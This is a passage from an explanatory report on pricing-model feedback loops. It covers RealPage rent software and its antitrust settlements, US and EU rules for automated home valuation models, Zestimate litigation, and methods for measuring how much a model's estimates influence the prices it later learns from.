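| Both charge $2,000 | 200 | $400,000 |
| Only the first charges $2,250 | 175 | $393,750 |
| Both charge $2,250 | 180 | $405,000 |

If the landlords compete, both charge $2,000, because neither can earn more by moving alone.

**A loop without coordination.** Only the first landlord uses software, and it learns only from that building's leases. The neighbour still charges $2,000. The software mistakenly recommends $2,100, and the landlord signs 190 leases at that rent. Because the software's next recommendation is the average signed rent, it will recommend $2,100 indefinitely, although the landlord would earn $1,000 more a month at $2,000.

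**Coordination without a loop.** Both landlords hire the same consultant, who gives them a fixed rule to charge $2,250. Nobody collects data or updates the rule. Tenants pay 12.5% more and 40 fewer households get an apartment, while each landlord's revenue rises by only 1.25%.

The loop can also lead to coordination. If a shared tool always moves both rents together, each building loses only 0.8 of a lease for a $10 increase, because tenants find the same increase next door. A model that learns from these records without accounting for the neighbour's rent will underestimate how sensitive tenants are to price. The most profitable rent then appears to be $2,250, the same as under the consultant's rule, even though nobody designed the model to coordinate.

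The Justice Department relied on more direct evidence in its case. It quoted a RealPage executive as predicting that landlords using the software would "likely move in unison versus against each other".

### Estimates of the effect on rents

Calder-Wang and Kim (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, matched management companies' adoption of pricing software with building-level rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019. Rents rose more in booms and fell more in busts at buildings with the software than at other buildings in the same market. This suggests that the software helped landlords respond to demand, which they can do without coordinating.

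To test for coordination, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how renters choose between buildings and compared how well the observed rents fitted two models, one in which each landlord maximises its own profit and one in which landlords using the same software maximise their joint profit. The joint-profit model fitted better. They estimated that coordination added an average of $25 a month to rents in about 4.2 million apartments, or roughly $1.3 billion a year.

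The White House Council of Economic Advisers reported a larger figure in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024). It estimated that coordination cost renters in buildings using pricing algorithms an average of $70 a month, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023.

Both figures depend on a model of what rents would have been if landlords had competed. In the two-building example, that rent follows from the assumption that each $10 increase loses one lease. If renters were less willing to move than assumed, landlords could charge more without coordinating, and a researcher who missed this would wrongly attribute the extra rent to coordination. Calder-Wang and Kim's data also end before RealPage launched AI Revenue Management in 2020, so their result provides little evidence about that product's regular retraining.

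RealPage denies that it harmed renters. Its lawyer Stephen Weissman said in ProPublica that using the data has lowered rents, filled empty apartments and increased competition. The rent cuts that Calder-Wang and Kim found in busts partly support this. According to the Justice Department, RealPage promised in its sales material that landlords would outperform competitors by 2% to 7%. Higher revenue alone would not prove coordination, because a landlord can also earn more by filling empty apartments.

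Occupancy helps to distinguish better forecasting from coordination. At a given level of demand, better forecasting should fill more apartments, while coordination raises rents by leaving more of them empty. ProPublica reports that prosecutors cited a landlord who raised rents by over 25% within 11 months of adopting the software, but without similar buildings for comparison, that increase shows little about the software's effect.

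### What the settlement allows

The Justice Department and RealPage filed their settlement in November 2025, and a federal judge in North Carolina approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage paid no damages to the federal government and admitted no wrongdoing.

Under the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), RealPage may generally use only public data and the property owner's own private data to make live recommendations. It may use private data pooled from different owners for training if the data are at least 12 months old and not from a lease still in effect. According to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), 12 months is the most common lease length and only about 7% of leases are longer. Lease data at least 16 months old therefore count as inactive.

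Even with old rents, RealPage may train only a model that predicts whether a tenant will accept a renewal offer. It may not use them to calculate a market rent or to rank a building against its competitors.

| Term of the settlement | Effect on the feedback loop | Effect on coordination |
|---|---|---|
| No private data from other owners in live recommendations | Stops rivals' newly signed rents from returning each night | Stops one landlord's private rents from guiding another's |
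| Training data at least 12 months old and from ended leases | Delays the return of rents the software influenced | Hides rivals' current rents and plans |
| Old private rents used only in the renewal model | Narrows what the software can learn from its own rents | Prevents a shared estimate of the market rent |
| No geographic detail finer than a state in current models, or than the nation in future ones | Dilutes errors from any one neighbourhood | Makes it harder to learn how local rivals behave |
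| Each landlord sets its own auto-accept limits and can freely refuse | May reduce reliance | Lets landlords respond differently |
| Equal room for rent rises and falls, and no lowering of leasing targets | Lets empty apartments pull rents down again | Removes a shared upward push |

The age limit slows the training loop without ending it, which also slows the correction of errors. Suppose each round of retraining halves an 8% error. With four rounds a year, the error falls to 0.5% within a year. If corrected data take a year to return, it falls only to 4%. The limit does more to hinder coordination than to stop the loop, since a rival's rent from last year is a poor guide to what that rival will charge tomorrow.

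The ban on live use has two exceptions. If a building lacks two years of its own records and its owner has no comparable building, RealPage may use data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area. RealPage may also make limited use of market surveys it conducted before September 30, 2024.

Public data leave a larger gap. If a landlord posts a rent the software recommended, the software can use that rent the next day to price a competitor's building. Asking rents are less informative where landlords negotiate private discounts, but RealPage had urged its clients to stop offering them. According to a 2023 presentation that the Justice Department cites, the share of apartments with concessions such as a free month had fallen from about 30% in 2013 to under 15%. For many apartments, the public asking rent may therefore be close to what a new tenant pays.

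Restricting data also can't prevent the kind of coordination in the consultant example, which needs no data. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) stresses how difficult RealPage made it to decline recommendations. In an attached commentary, the institute's senior counsel David O. Fisher questioned whether the settlement would stop RealPage from serving as what the institute called an "algorithmic cartel manager". The rules on auto-accept, refusals and price floors address part of this concern, but competing landlords can still use the same model.

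A monitor will check RealPage's compliance with the settlement for three years, with access to the company's code, training documents and staff. The monitor's listed duties concern how RealPage uses data and builds its products, and do not include measuring the effect on rents. The monitor's reports are confidential. The settlement lasts seven years, though the Justice Department can end it after four.

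### Other lawsuits and state laws

In a separate class action brought by renters, a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements with RealPage and landlords worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Greystar, which manages over 820,000 rental units, also reached a court-approved settlement with the Justice Department and agreed to pay nine states $7 million, Courthouse News reported.

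Some state cases continue. Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports a ruling that the attorneys general of four states and the District of Columbia can seek fines and court orders, but not damages for residents whose claims the class action settled. In the North Carolina case, states have argued that the federal settlement does not end their own claims.

A New York law that took effect in December 2025 goes further than the federal settlement. It bars landlords from setting rents with software that collects prices, supply or lease dates from two or more owners, processes them with an algorithm and recommends rents or occupancy levels. The law covers training as well as live recommendations and makes no exception for old data. It would therefore prevent other owners' rents from returning to the model by either path, and it would remove the shared tool. A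 landlord could still use software that learns only from its own buildings, as in the example of a loop without coordination.

RealPage sued to block the New York law in November 2025. It argued that the law bans recommendations even when they are based on public information, and that the First Amendment protects such advice as speech. Anyone may lawfully read public asking rents, but the rent recommended to one landlord can influence the rent recommended to another through them, and the federal settlement leaves this same gap open.

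California's AB 325 took effect in January 2026 and applies to prices in every industry. It prohibits using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing anyone to adopt the price the algorithm recommends. It also makes it easier for plaintiffs to get such a case past the first stage. The law sets no minimum age for the data, so a model can keep learning from recent rents if there is no unlawful agreement or coercion. It would affect the loop mainly through the ban on coercion, which could reduce reliance on the model if landlords refuse more of its recommendations.

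## Rules for valuation models in the United States and Europe

RealPage's settlement restricts which rents its software can be trained on. No regulator has placed a similar restriction on home valuation models. Since October 2025, US mortgage lenders have had to control the quality of the automated valuation models they use. The obvious check is to compare estimates with sale prices, but if an error in an estimate has already raised or lowered the sale price, the comparison misses that part of the error. European bank rules, unlike the US rule, require banks to allow for the possibility that market prices are too high. The EU's AI Act has a clause on feedback loops, but home valuation is not on its list of high-risk uses.

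### Which models and decisions the US rule covers

Congress required the rule in the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the financial crisis, but the agencies did not propose one until June 2023. The Federal Register's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024) contains the final version. Six agencies issued it together: three bank supervisors (the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation), the National Credit Union Administration, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and FHFA.

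The rule defines an AVM more narrowly than engineers do. It covers a computerised model only if a mortgage lender, or a company that packages mortgages into securities, uses it to determine the value of a borrower's main home. The rule can therefore apply to only some uses of the same software.

| Use of a valuation model | Covered by the rule? |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether to make a mortgage on the borrower's main home | Yes |
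| Changing a loan, or cutting or suspending a home equity credit line | Yes |
| Deciding whether to waive an appraisal | Yes, but Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac is responsible, not the lender |
| Preparing an "evaluation", a simpler valuation that banks may use for some loans | Yes |
| Helping a licensed appraiser prepare an appraisal | No |
| Reviewing a finished appraisal | No |
| Tracking the value of homes behind existing loans | No |
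| Valuing a holiday home | No |
| Publishing an estimate on a website | No |

The agencies left appraisers' use of models out of the rule because an appraiser must be able to support a valuation independently of any model. They also left out the use of models to review appraisals, because the appraisal, not the review, determines the value. But a review can still affect a sale. If an appraiser accepts a price of $400,000 and a reviewing model values the home at $370,000, the lender may order a second appraisal, and the sale may then fall through. In that case, a model outside the rule has influenced which price enters the public record.

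One commenter asked the agencies to make Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac show borrowers the valuation behind an appraisal waiver. The agencies replied that this was outside the scope of the rule. Withholding the figure makes it harder for borrowers to challenge it, but also limits the feedback loop, since buyers and sellers can't adjust their price to it.

### Lenders' objections and the agencies' replies

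The rule requires lenders to adopt policies and control systems designed to meet five standards:

- a high level of confidence in the estimates;
- protection against data manipulation;
- an effort to avoid conflicts of interest;
- tests and reviews of randomly chosen valuations;
- compliance with nondiscrimination laws.

The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) points out that only the nondiscrimination standard goes beyond what Congress wrote. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Takes Sweeping Action to Address Racial Bias in Home Valuations* (2023) presented the proposed rule as a way to prevent algorithmic bias. The rule sets no maximum error, sample size or testing schedule.

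Most of the roughly 50 commenters liked this flexibility, but many lenders doubted that they could meet the standards. They buy their models from vendors who keep the data and methods secret, so several wanted the rule to apply to the vendors instead. The agencies replied that Congress had written the law for lenders and issuers of mortgage securities. A lender doesn't have to run its own tests, but it can't rely solely on the vendor's assurances and has to judge whether the vendor's testing is good enough.

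Small lenders added that they make too few loans to produce meaningful statistics. One commenter proposed exempting loans of up to $400,000 that a lender keeps on its own books. The agencies refused because the statute contains no exemptions, but they said a small lender's controls could be simpler than a large one's.

The nondiscrimination standard drew the sharpest disagreement. Supporters argued that models trained on past sales can reproduce past prejudice. Opponents replied that existing law already banned discrimination, that documented cases of biased AVMs were rare, and that community banks might go back to more expensive appraisals, especially in rural areas. The agencies kept the standard and referred lenders to existing fair-lending guidance. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Federal agencies finalize automated valuation model rule* (2024) objected that regulators had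 still not explained how to ensure that an AVM complies.

A minority of commenters wanted fixed testing requirements. The agencies answered that detailed rules would become unmanageable as the technology changed. This is a good reason not to prescribe how engineers build a model, but a weaker reason not to prescribe the test, because the choice of test can decide whether a model looks accurate. For example, Zillow's median error is about four times as large for homes off the market as for homes on it. The rule does not specify which of two such figures a lender should use.

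One commenter asked for guidance on whether AVMs should use pricing information at all, which came close to raising the feedback loop. The agencies decided not to issue further guidance.

### How the standards apply to a feedback loop

A lender would normally justify *confidence in the estimates* with a record of accurate predictions. But if reliance on the model hides part of its error, as in Malik and Manzoor's theory, that record can improve as the model's influence grows, even if the model gets no better at valuing homes.

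*Data manipulation* suggests deliberate tampering, such as reporting a false floor area or arranging a sale at an artificial price. Suppose a dozen homes in one neighbourhood sell for 10% too much. If investors arranged the sales to raise nearby valuations, a lender's controls should catch those sales. If ordinary buyers paid those prices because the Zestimates were too high, the lender's model receives the same misleading data even though nobody manipulated it.

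The *conflict of interest* standard can keep some errors from reaching a sale. Suppose a loan officer who is paid for each completed loan can choose among three models. If the models' errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 5%, the highest estimate will be about 4.2% too high on average. A lender can prevent the officer from picking the highest estimate by choosing the model in advance. This does not help if all three models have learned the same error from the same sale prices.

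A test for discrimination can give the wrong result if people rely on estimates more in some neighbourhoods than in others. Suppose a model values homes 10% too low in one neighbourhood, where reliance (α) is 0.5, and 5% too low in another, where nobody relies on it. Half the error in the first neighbourhood passes into sale prices, so the estimates are about 5% below sale prices in both. The test would show equal treatment, although the true error is twice as large in the first neighbourhood. *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market* describes greater uncertainty in poor neighbourhoods, so reliance could well differ in this way.

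### Whether random testing would find the error

Random testing can detect only the part of a model's error that buyers and sellers have not built into sale prices. Suppose a model values every home in a town 5% too high, and individual sale prices vary around its estimates with a standard deviation of 10%. The table shows the average error that a test against sale prices would find and the number of sales needed for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level.

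| Reliance (α) | Average error in the test | Sales needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 32 |
| 0.15 | 4.25% | 44 |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 126 |
| 0.8 | 1% | 785 |
| 0.95 | 0.25% | about 12,600 |
| 1 | 0% | No number is enough |

At the reliance of 0.15 that Malik and Manzoor measured for the Zestimate, the test works well, though a community bank with 30 sales a year could easily miss the error. At a reliance of 0.8, a large lender would probably detect an error but would badly underestimate it. More data would not correct the underestimate, because the lender would still measure an average error of 1% with a million sales. If it tolerated errors of up to 2%, the model would pass.

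Reliance on a lender's own model is probably low, since buyers and sellers usually agree on a price before the lender runs it. The model is more likely to pick up an error from published estimates. Suppose Zestimates in a town are 10% too high and reliance on them is 0.15. Sale prices are then 1.5% too high, and so are the estimates of a lender's model trained on those prices. The lender won't detect the error by testing the model on other sales from the same town, because those prices are too high by the same amount. The same would be true if reliance were 0.8 and the model's estimates were 8% too high. The lender loses money only if prices later fall back and borrowers default.

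The test results also depend on which sales are sampled. Suppose five homes sell for their true value of $300,000, and a model values them at $270,000, $285,000, $300,000, $315,000 and $330,000. The model is right on average. If it approves any price no more than 5% above its estimate, after rounding, it approves every home except the first. The other four estimates average $307,500, so the model would appear to be 2.5% too high in a test of approved sales. Lowering every estimate to correct this would make the model undervalue homes on average, and it would then reject the second home as well. Sampling from all applications avoids this mistake, but the rule leaves the choice to the lender.

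Testers can also use estimates made before each home was listed, so that a model doesn't appear accurate merely because it used the asking price. A published estimate may still have influenced the owner and the buyer.

### The rule and bank guidance in late 2026

In February 2025, Representative Andrew Clyde introduced resolutions to overturn the rule, one for each agency's version. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.J. Res. 48* (2025), for example, would leave the Federal Reserve's version with "no force or effect". LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists no action on the FDIC resolution after its referral to a committee on the day Clyde introduced it. If the resolutions had passed, Dodd-Frank would still have required the agencies to issue a rule, but the Congressional Review Act would have stopped them from issuing substantially the same one without a new law.

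FHFA's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024) still lists the rule as final, effective October 1, 2025. The six agencies enforce it for the institutions they oversee, and the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general also have a role in enforcement.

The guidance around the rule has changed more than the rule. When commenters asked how to test a model, the agencies often referred them to guidance that regulators had first issued in 2011 on *model risk*, the risk of loss from decisions based on a model's output. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded that guidance on April 17, 2026, and announced a shorter replacement from the three bank supervisors.

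The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, still recommends checking models before and during use and having independent experts challenge them. But it is not binding, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. Supervisors expect it to matter mainly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI but covers other AI models, so it applies to an ordinary AVM built on a neural network. The AVM rule is still law, so a bank that breaks it can face penalties. Small lenders, who had asked for the most help in following the rule, now have less guidance meant for them.

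The guidance recommends comparing a model's output with "real-world outcomes", which has the same weakness as random testing if the model has influenced those outcomes. It also recommends that banks consider the combined risk of models that depend on the same data or assumptions. This could help with the feedback loop, because a bank might notice that several of its AVMs learn from the same sale prices. But the guidance addresses a bank's own risk, so the bank would have less reason to ask who else had influenced those prices.

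In July 2025, the federal government also disbanded its task force on bias in home valuation, though Orrick's *HUD, OMB update appraisal policies and disband task force* (2025) reports that the agencies stressed that fair-lending laws still apply. An April 2025 executive order had told federal agencies to give low priority to *disparate-impact* cases, in which a policy that treats everyone alike has unequal effects. Concerns about a model that never uses race as an input would usually be of this kind, so federal enforcement of the nondiscrimination standard is likely to be weaker than intended.

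US lenders may soon use valuation models more. An executive order in March 2026 asked regulators to consider expanding the use of alternative valuation models and AI valuation, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Executive order seeks to promote mortgage lending by community and smaller banks* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Access to Mortgage Credit* (2026) also mentions cutting unnecessary appraisals for low-risk loans. The order does not itself change any regulation, as Cooley's *Executive Order Seeks to Expand Access to Mortgage Credit* explains.

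In an August letter to bank regulators, three trade groups proposed raising the value below which a home loan needs no appraisal from $400,000 to $625,000. They also proposed letting banks use automated tools as the main check on a valuation without asking their regulator first (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). ICBA, which represents community banks and signed the letter, adds the condition that banks keep suitable controls on those tools (ICBA, 2026).

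The higher threshold would mean that more homes get an evaluation instead of an appraisal, and the rule covers AVMs used in evaluations. The second proposal, by contrast, would expand the use of AVMs that only review finished valuations, which the rule's five standards do not cover.

Appraisers responded in the Appraisal Institute's *Appraisal Coalition Letter to Banking Agencies* that regulators should first produce evidence that fewer appraisals would not create unacceptable risks. Appraisers have a commercial interest in the outcome, but the request is reasonable. Regulators could also use a study of those risks to check whether sale prices change where appraisals become less common.

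### Why the Zestimate falls outside

The AVM rule covers only models that lenders and issuers of mortgage securities use to value collateral. It does not apply to the estimates on real estate websites, though the CFPB noted when it approved the rule that many people use those sites to track their home's value. The rule would cover the Zestimate if a lender used it to decide on a loan. One commenter asked for a definition for consumers that disclosed how uncertain AVMs are, but the agencies replied that this would depart too far from the statute.

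Homeowners have challenged the Zestimate in court. In 2017, three members of the Patel family and a company sued Zillow on behalf of Illinois owners whose properties appeared on its website, according to GeekWire. The Columbian's *Lawsuit dismissed against Zillow* describes their complaint that Zillow misled consumers, made it harder for owners to sell and refused to correct disputed estimates.

Judge Amy St. Eve dismissed the case, *Patel v. Zillow*, that August. Techdirt's *Court Dumps Lawsuit Against Zillow Over Its Inaccurate 'Zestimates'* (2017) reports that the court considered Zestimates "nonactionable statements of opinion" and found no violation of Illinois real estate law. The owners amended their complaint, and St. Eve dismissed it permanently in May 2018, according to Inman's *Judge dismisses amended lawsuit over Zillow's Zestimate tool* (2018). She held that Zestimates "are not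 false or misleading representations of fact likely to confuse consumers", as quoted in The Real Deal's *Case dismissed* (2018). A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2019.

The court's reasoning does not settle whether Zestimates affect prices. An owner can understand that a Zestimate is only an estimate and still use it to choose an asking price, so the strong effect on list prices that Fu and colleagues found does not depend on deception. Consumer law is poorly suited to this kind of influence because it is concerned with whether a company misled people about its product.

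A 2018 lawsuit came closer to the feedback loop. EJ MGT, a New Jersey seller, sued Zillow, alleging that a low Zestimate had put off several buyers. According to GeekWire's *Judge dismisses antitrust lawsuit Zillow Group's Zestimate home valuation tool*, Zillow let some partner brokers move the Zestimate further down their listings, and EJ MGT argued that this harmed competition. A federal judge dismissed the claim. Even if the antitrust claim had succeeded, it would not have tested the Zestimate's accuracy, because it concerned who could make the estimate less prominent.

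RealTrends' *Zillow dodges Vermont FSBO antitrust lawsuit* reports that the similarly named Picket Fence Preview case, also dismissed, concerned Zillow's advertising and its listings for homes that owners sell themselves, not Zestimates. The Federal Trade Commission's case against Opendoor involved home values but concerned what the company had promised sellers.

### European bank rules that question the market price

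The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation sets how much capital a bank needs to cover possible losses. A bank needs less capital for a mortgage when the home securing it is worth more, so the regulation limits the value that the bank may count. Under amendments that have applied since January 2025, an independent valuer must use "prudently conservative" criteria. The value must exclude expected price increases and allow for the chance that the current market value is well above what the home could sustain over the life of the loan.

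Under the regulation, then, a market price can be wrong. A US lender typically accepts the sale price if the valuation supports it, whereas a European bank may have to value the home below its sale price even if the model's estimate matches the market price. But the regulation gives no formula for the sustainable value, and a valuer whose only evidence is recent sale prices may estimate it no better than the model does.

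A more mechanical limit applies when a bank revalues a home it has already lent against. Unless the owner has improved the home, the new value can't exceed its average value over the past six years or its value when the bank made the loan, whichever is higher. Suppose a bank values a home at €300,000 five years in a row, and a model's error then raises the market value to €360,000. The six-year average is €310,000, so the bank can count an increase of 3.3% instead of 20%. If prices stayed at €360,000, the bank could count the full amount after six years.

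This slows the spread of a shared error into bank lending but has little effect on new purchases. If the identical house next door sells for €360,000, no earlier loan value limits the bank. The bank then relies on the valuer to judge whether the price is sustainable.

The regulation also doesn't stop a buyer from paying too much. Suppose someone borrows €240,000 to buy a home for €330,000, but the valuer puts its value at only €300,000. Under the regulation's standard method, the part of the loan up to 55% of the home's value gets a risk weight of 20%, and the rest typically gets 75%. The lower valuation moves €16,500 of the loan from the 20% weight to the 75% weight. With a minimum capital requirement of 8%, the bank needs about €726 more of its own funds. That is too little to discourage most loans, so the rule protects banks from inflated prices more than it prevents them.

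### Europe's conditions for statistical valuation

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common standards for bank supervisors, set conditions for valuation models in its 2020 *Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring*. When a bank makes a loan, a qualified valuer is responsible for the valuation and may use a statistical model for support. Models have a larger role after the loan is made, when the bank monitors the home's value. In the United States, by contrast, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac can accept a purchase price without any human valuation.

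The EBA's conditions are more specific than the five US standards. A model has to reflect the individual property and its location in enough detail, for example by postcode. Banks have to base it on a large, representative sample of recent, high-quality data, understand its method and assumptions, and account for its uncertainty. The amended Capital Requirements Regulation includes similar conditions for models that monitor property values.

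However, banks also have to test these models regularly against "actual observed transaction prices". This is more precise than the US requirement for random testing, but it has the same weakness. A model that learned its error from sale prices will pass a test against other sale prices with the same error. Under the European rules, banks therefore have to question market prices when deciding how much value to count, but still use those prices to check whether their models are accurate.

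### The AI Act's clause on feedback loops

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its strictest duties on AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate and robust. If they keep learning after release, developers must also eliminate or reduce the risk of "biased outputs influencing input for future operations (feedback loops)". Article 10 requires developers to examine training data for harmful biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs.

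This describes much of what happens when an estimate affects a list price, which then affects the next estimate. But the duties would apply to a home valuation model only if it were high-risk, and the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include valuing property. The nearest entry covers systems that assess a person's creditworthiness. A lender that built home valuation into such a system might bring the whole system under the Act. An AVM that values only the home, or a website that publishes estimates, would not normally count as high-risk. The Act's preamble also excludes systems that EU law provides for calculating banks' capital requirements.

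As adopted, the Act applied these duties to the listed uses from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The duties do not cover an ordinary AVM, so neither date affects it.

Even if the EU added home valuation to the list, the clause might not cover every feedback loop. It clearly covers a system that updates itself in use, but less clearly one that engineers retrain offline on new sales and re-release every few months, even though the same error can return through the new data. "Biased" could also mean only unfair to certain groups, in which case the clause might not cover a model that overvalued every home in a city by 10%.

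A developer who did fall under the clause would still need a way to show that the loop was small, which accuracy against sale prices would not do. The clause sets a goal that the US rule lacks, but it does not specify how to measure whether a developer has met it.

| Rule | What it mainly addresses | What it can do about the loop |
|---|---|---|
| US AVM rule | The model | Detect errors that have not passed into sale prices |
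| US model risk guidance | The model | Encourage large banks to look for errors their models share |
| EU prudent valuation | Prices, as banks count them | Slow the passage of inflated prices into bank lending |
| EBA conditions for models | The model | Detect local errors that have not passed into sale prices |
| AI Act, Article 15 | The model, in high-risk uses | Require developers to reduce loops, but not in an ordinary AVM |
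| US consumer law, as applied to the Zestimate | Neither | Stop misleading claims about an estimate |

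## How the cases compare, and what overseers can measure

The cases differ most in who can refuse the model's number and who loses money when it is wrong.

| Case | How the estimate reaches the price | Strength | Data it alters | What limited it | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zestimate | Owners and buyers read it | α of about 0.15, possibly up to 0.8 | List and sale prices | People's own judgement | Zillow, and anyone who copies its pages |
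| Opendoor | The offer becomes the price | α of 1 in its own purchases, about 0.06 across a city where it buys 6% of homes | Purchase and resale prices | It has to resell each home | Opendoor; deeds show its purchases but not refused offers |
| Zillow Offers | The offer, plus staff overlays, becomes the price | Feedback caused perhaps 1% to 9% of the overpayment | Purchase and resale prices, possibly later Zestimates | Losses within months | Zillow |
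| Mortgage models | They let an agreed price stand or send it to an appraiser | Not measured | Which sales close, and which homes get an appraisal | Appraisers as a fallback | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac |
| RealPage | Landlords accept its rent, sometimes automatically | α not measured; coordination added an estimated $25 to $70 a month | Rents and vacancies | Empty apartments, managers' refusals, now a settlement | RealPage, and now a monitor |

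Researchers know most about the Zestimate because it appears on public web pages, but even in that case estimates of reliance vary widely. Nobody has published a value of α for mortgage models or rent software. The companies that run those models hold the records that would determine it, so much of what an overseer can do depends on access to those records.

### Recording every estimate that people saw

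The cheapest measure is for the company to log each estimate, along with the range displayed around it, the time, the model version and whether anyone opened the page. Zillow's charts of past Zestimates can't replace this log, because Zillow recalculates the past values. If Zillow refreshes 116 million estimates three times a week and each entry takes 32 bytes, a year's log would take up about 580 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

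Overseers may not be able to tell from even a perfect log how much people rely on the model. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves that they can't if the model always gives the same estimate for the same features. Suppose a model values every home at $200 a square foot, and homes do sell for $200 a square foot. Buyers might pay that much anyway, or they might be following the estimate. Both explanations fit every sale in the log, and they differ only in what would happen if the company switched to $220 a square foot. Prices would stay the same under the first explanation and rise by 10% under the second.

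An analyst can detect reliance on the estimates from a log if the estimates contain some randomness, because two identical homes then get different estimates and the analyst can compare their prices. The analyst can also detect it if the model is more complicated than the way buyers value homes. If buyers pay a constant amount per square foot but the model's estimates curve upward for large homes, a similar curve in sale prices must come from the model. That assumption about buyers is hard to defend in housing, because engineers made the models complicated to reflect how complicated home values are.

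The remaining way to measure a model's effect is to use an output that comes in steps. Fannie Mae's software either offers an appraisal waiver or doesn't, so an analyst could compare applications just above and below the cut-off, where the homes are nearly alike. If more sales fall through or end in a price cut on the side without waivers, the model's decision is the likely cause. This comparison fails if buyers or lenders can adjust an application to qualify for a waiver, as some may have done under the old 80% limit on loan-to-value ratios.

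Mendler-Dünner and her co-authors tested these conditions on US census data, with simulated effects of predictions on incomes. They trained a second model that used the logged predictions as an input, then used it to estimate what would happen under a new prediction model. The second model did well if any one of the conditions held, but did worse than a model that ignored the logged predictions if none held. A company that logs everything and then runs an ordinary regression can therefore get misleading results.

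The proofs also assume that a prediction about one person affects only that person's outcome and does not change the input features. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues list both assumptions as limitations, and both fail in housing. One home's sale price affects its neighbours' estimates, and owners see the Zestimate before choosing a list price, which is an input to Zillow's model.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a study that applied the method outside housing, to Wisconsin's early-warning system for students at risk of dropping out of high school. If the warnings lead schools to help, a prediction of high risk should make dropping out less likely, so a system that helps students would look less accurate than one that has no effect.

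### Withholding or randomising some estimates

Malik and Manzoor's proposal to hide or slightly alter some Zestimates would supply the missing randomness. In the simplest version, the company randomly splits homes into two groups, slightly raises the estimates in one, and compares the groups' sale prices. The table shows how many sales each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level, assuming sale prices vary around the estimates with a standard deviation of 10%.

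| Reliance (α) | Sales per group if the estimates differ by 2% | Sales per group if they differ by 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 17,400 | 2,800 |
| 0.5 | 1,600 | 250 |
| 0.8 | 610 | 100 |

Zillow could run even the largest of these tests on less than 1% of a year's US home sales, but a small website or a regulator interested in one town could not.

The cost falls on buyers and sellers who didn't agree to take part. On a $400,000 home, a 2% difference in the estimate is $8,000. At a reliance of 0.15, that moves the price by $1,200, which one side of the sale gains and the other loses. Raising half the estimates by 1% and lowering the other half by 1% keeps the average price the same and limits the typical effect on any one sale to $600.

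An owner whose Zestimate was lowered may also compare it with a neighbour's. The company can avoid this problem by giving whole neighbourhoods the same treatment, but it then needs more sales. If each neighbourhood has 50 sales and 5% of the variation in prices is common to a neighbourhood, the company needs about 3.5 times as many sales, or 60,000 per group in the hardest case.

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, worked out the numbers for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a sale goes through. Their method assigns predictions at random before anyone has trained a model, and then checks whether the outcomes differ. If *p* and *q* are the chances of a "yes" under the two predictions, the minimum number of cases per group at the 5% significance level is

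N = 3.84 × (p + q) × (2 − p − q) ÷ (2 × (p − q)²)

If 90% of home purchases go through when a model approves the price and 88% when it doesn't, the formula gives about 1,900 cases per group. If the figures are 90% and 89%, it gives about 7,200. These are low estimates, because a test with that many cases would find the effect only about half the time. An 80% chance of finding it requires roughly twice as many.

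Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "region of indistinguishability" for the effects that a trial can't detect with a given budget. A small trial that finds nothing therefore gives overseers only weak evidence that a model has no influence. A company should state in advance the smallest effect its trial could detect.

Random assignment is much harder to justify when an important decision depends on the prediction. In lending, it would mean setting some borrowers' terms by lottery, which Mendler-Dünner and her co-authors note is ruled out by regulation. A lender could limit the lottery to cases near its model's decision threshold, but the result would then apply only to those cases.

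Some systems produce random variation without an experiment. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes logging what an algorithm could have shown a user but didn't, along with the probability of each option. Recommendation systems often choose among candidates partly at random, and generative models choose each word that way. An ordinary AVM gives one estimate per home, so its operator would have to add randomness.

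### Measuring a firm's power over prices

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) defines a measure of how strongly a firm can influence people through its model. An investigator specifies a population, a set of changes the firm could make to its algorithm, and a way to measure how much people's data change. The firm's *performative power* is the largest average change in the data that any of those algorithm changes could cause.

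For Zillow, the population might be all homes sold in a year, the actions raising or lowering Zestimates by up to 5%, and the outcome the sale price. Zillow's power would then be 0.75% of the sale price if reliance is 0.15, and 4% if it is 0.8. If the outcome is the list price instead, the response Fu and colleagues measured over 2019 implies a power of 3.7%.

The definition takes the largest effect of any action, so measuring the effect of a single action gives a lower bound. In search advertising, for example, moving an ad from the second slot to the first raised its clicks by 0.0048 per view, or 21% of the second slot's rate. Hardt and colleagues took that figure from an existing study and needed no access to the search engine.

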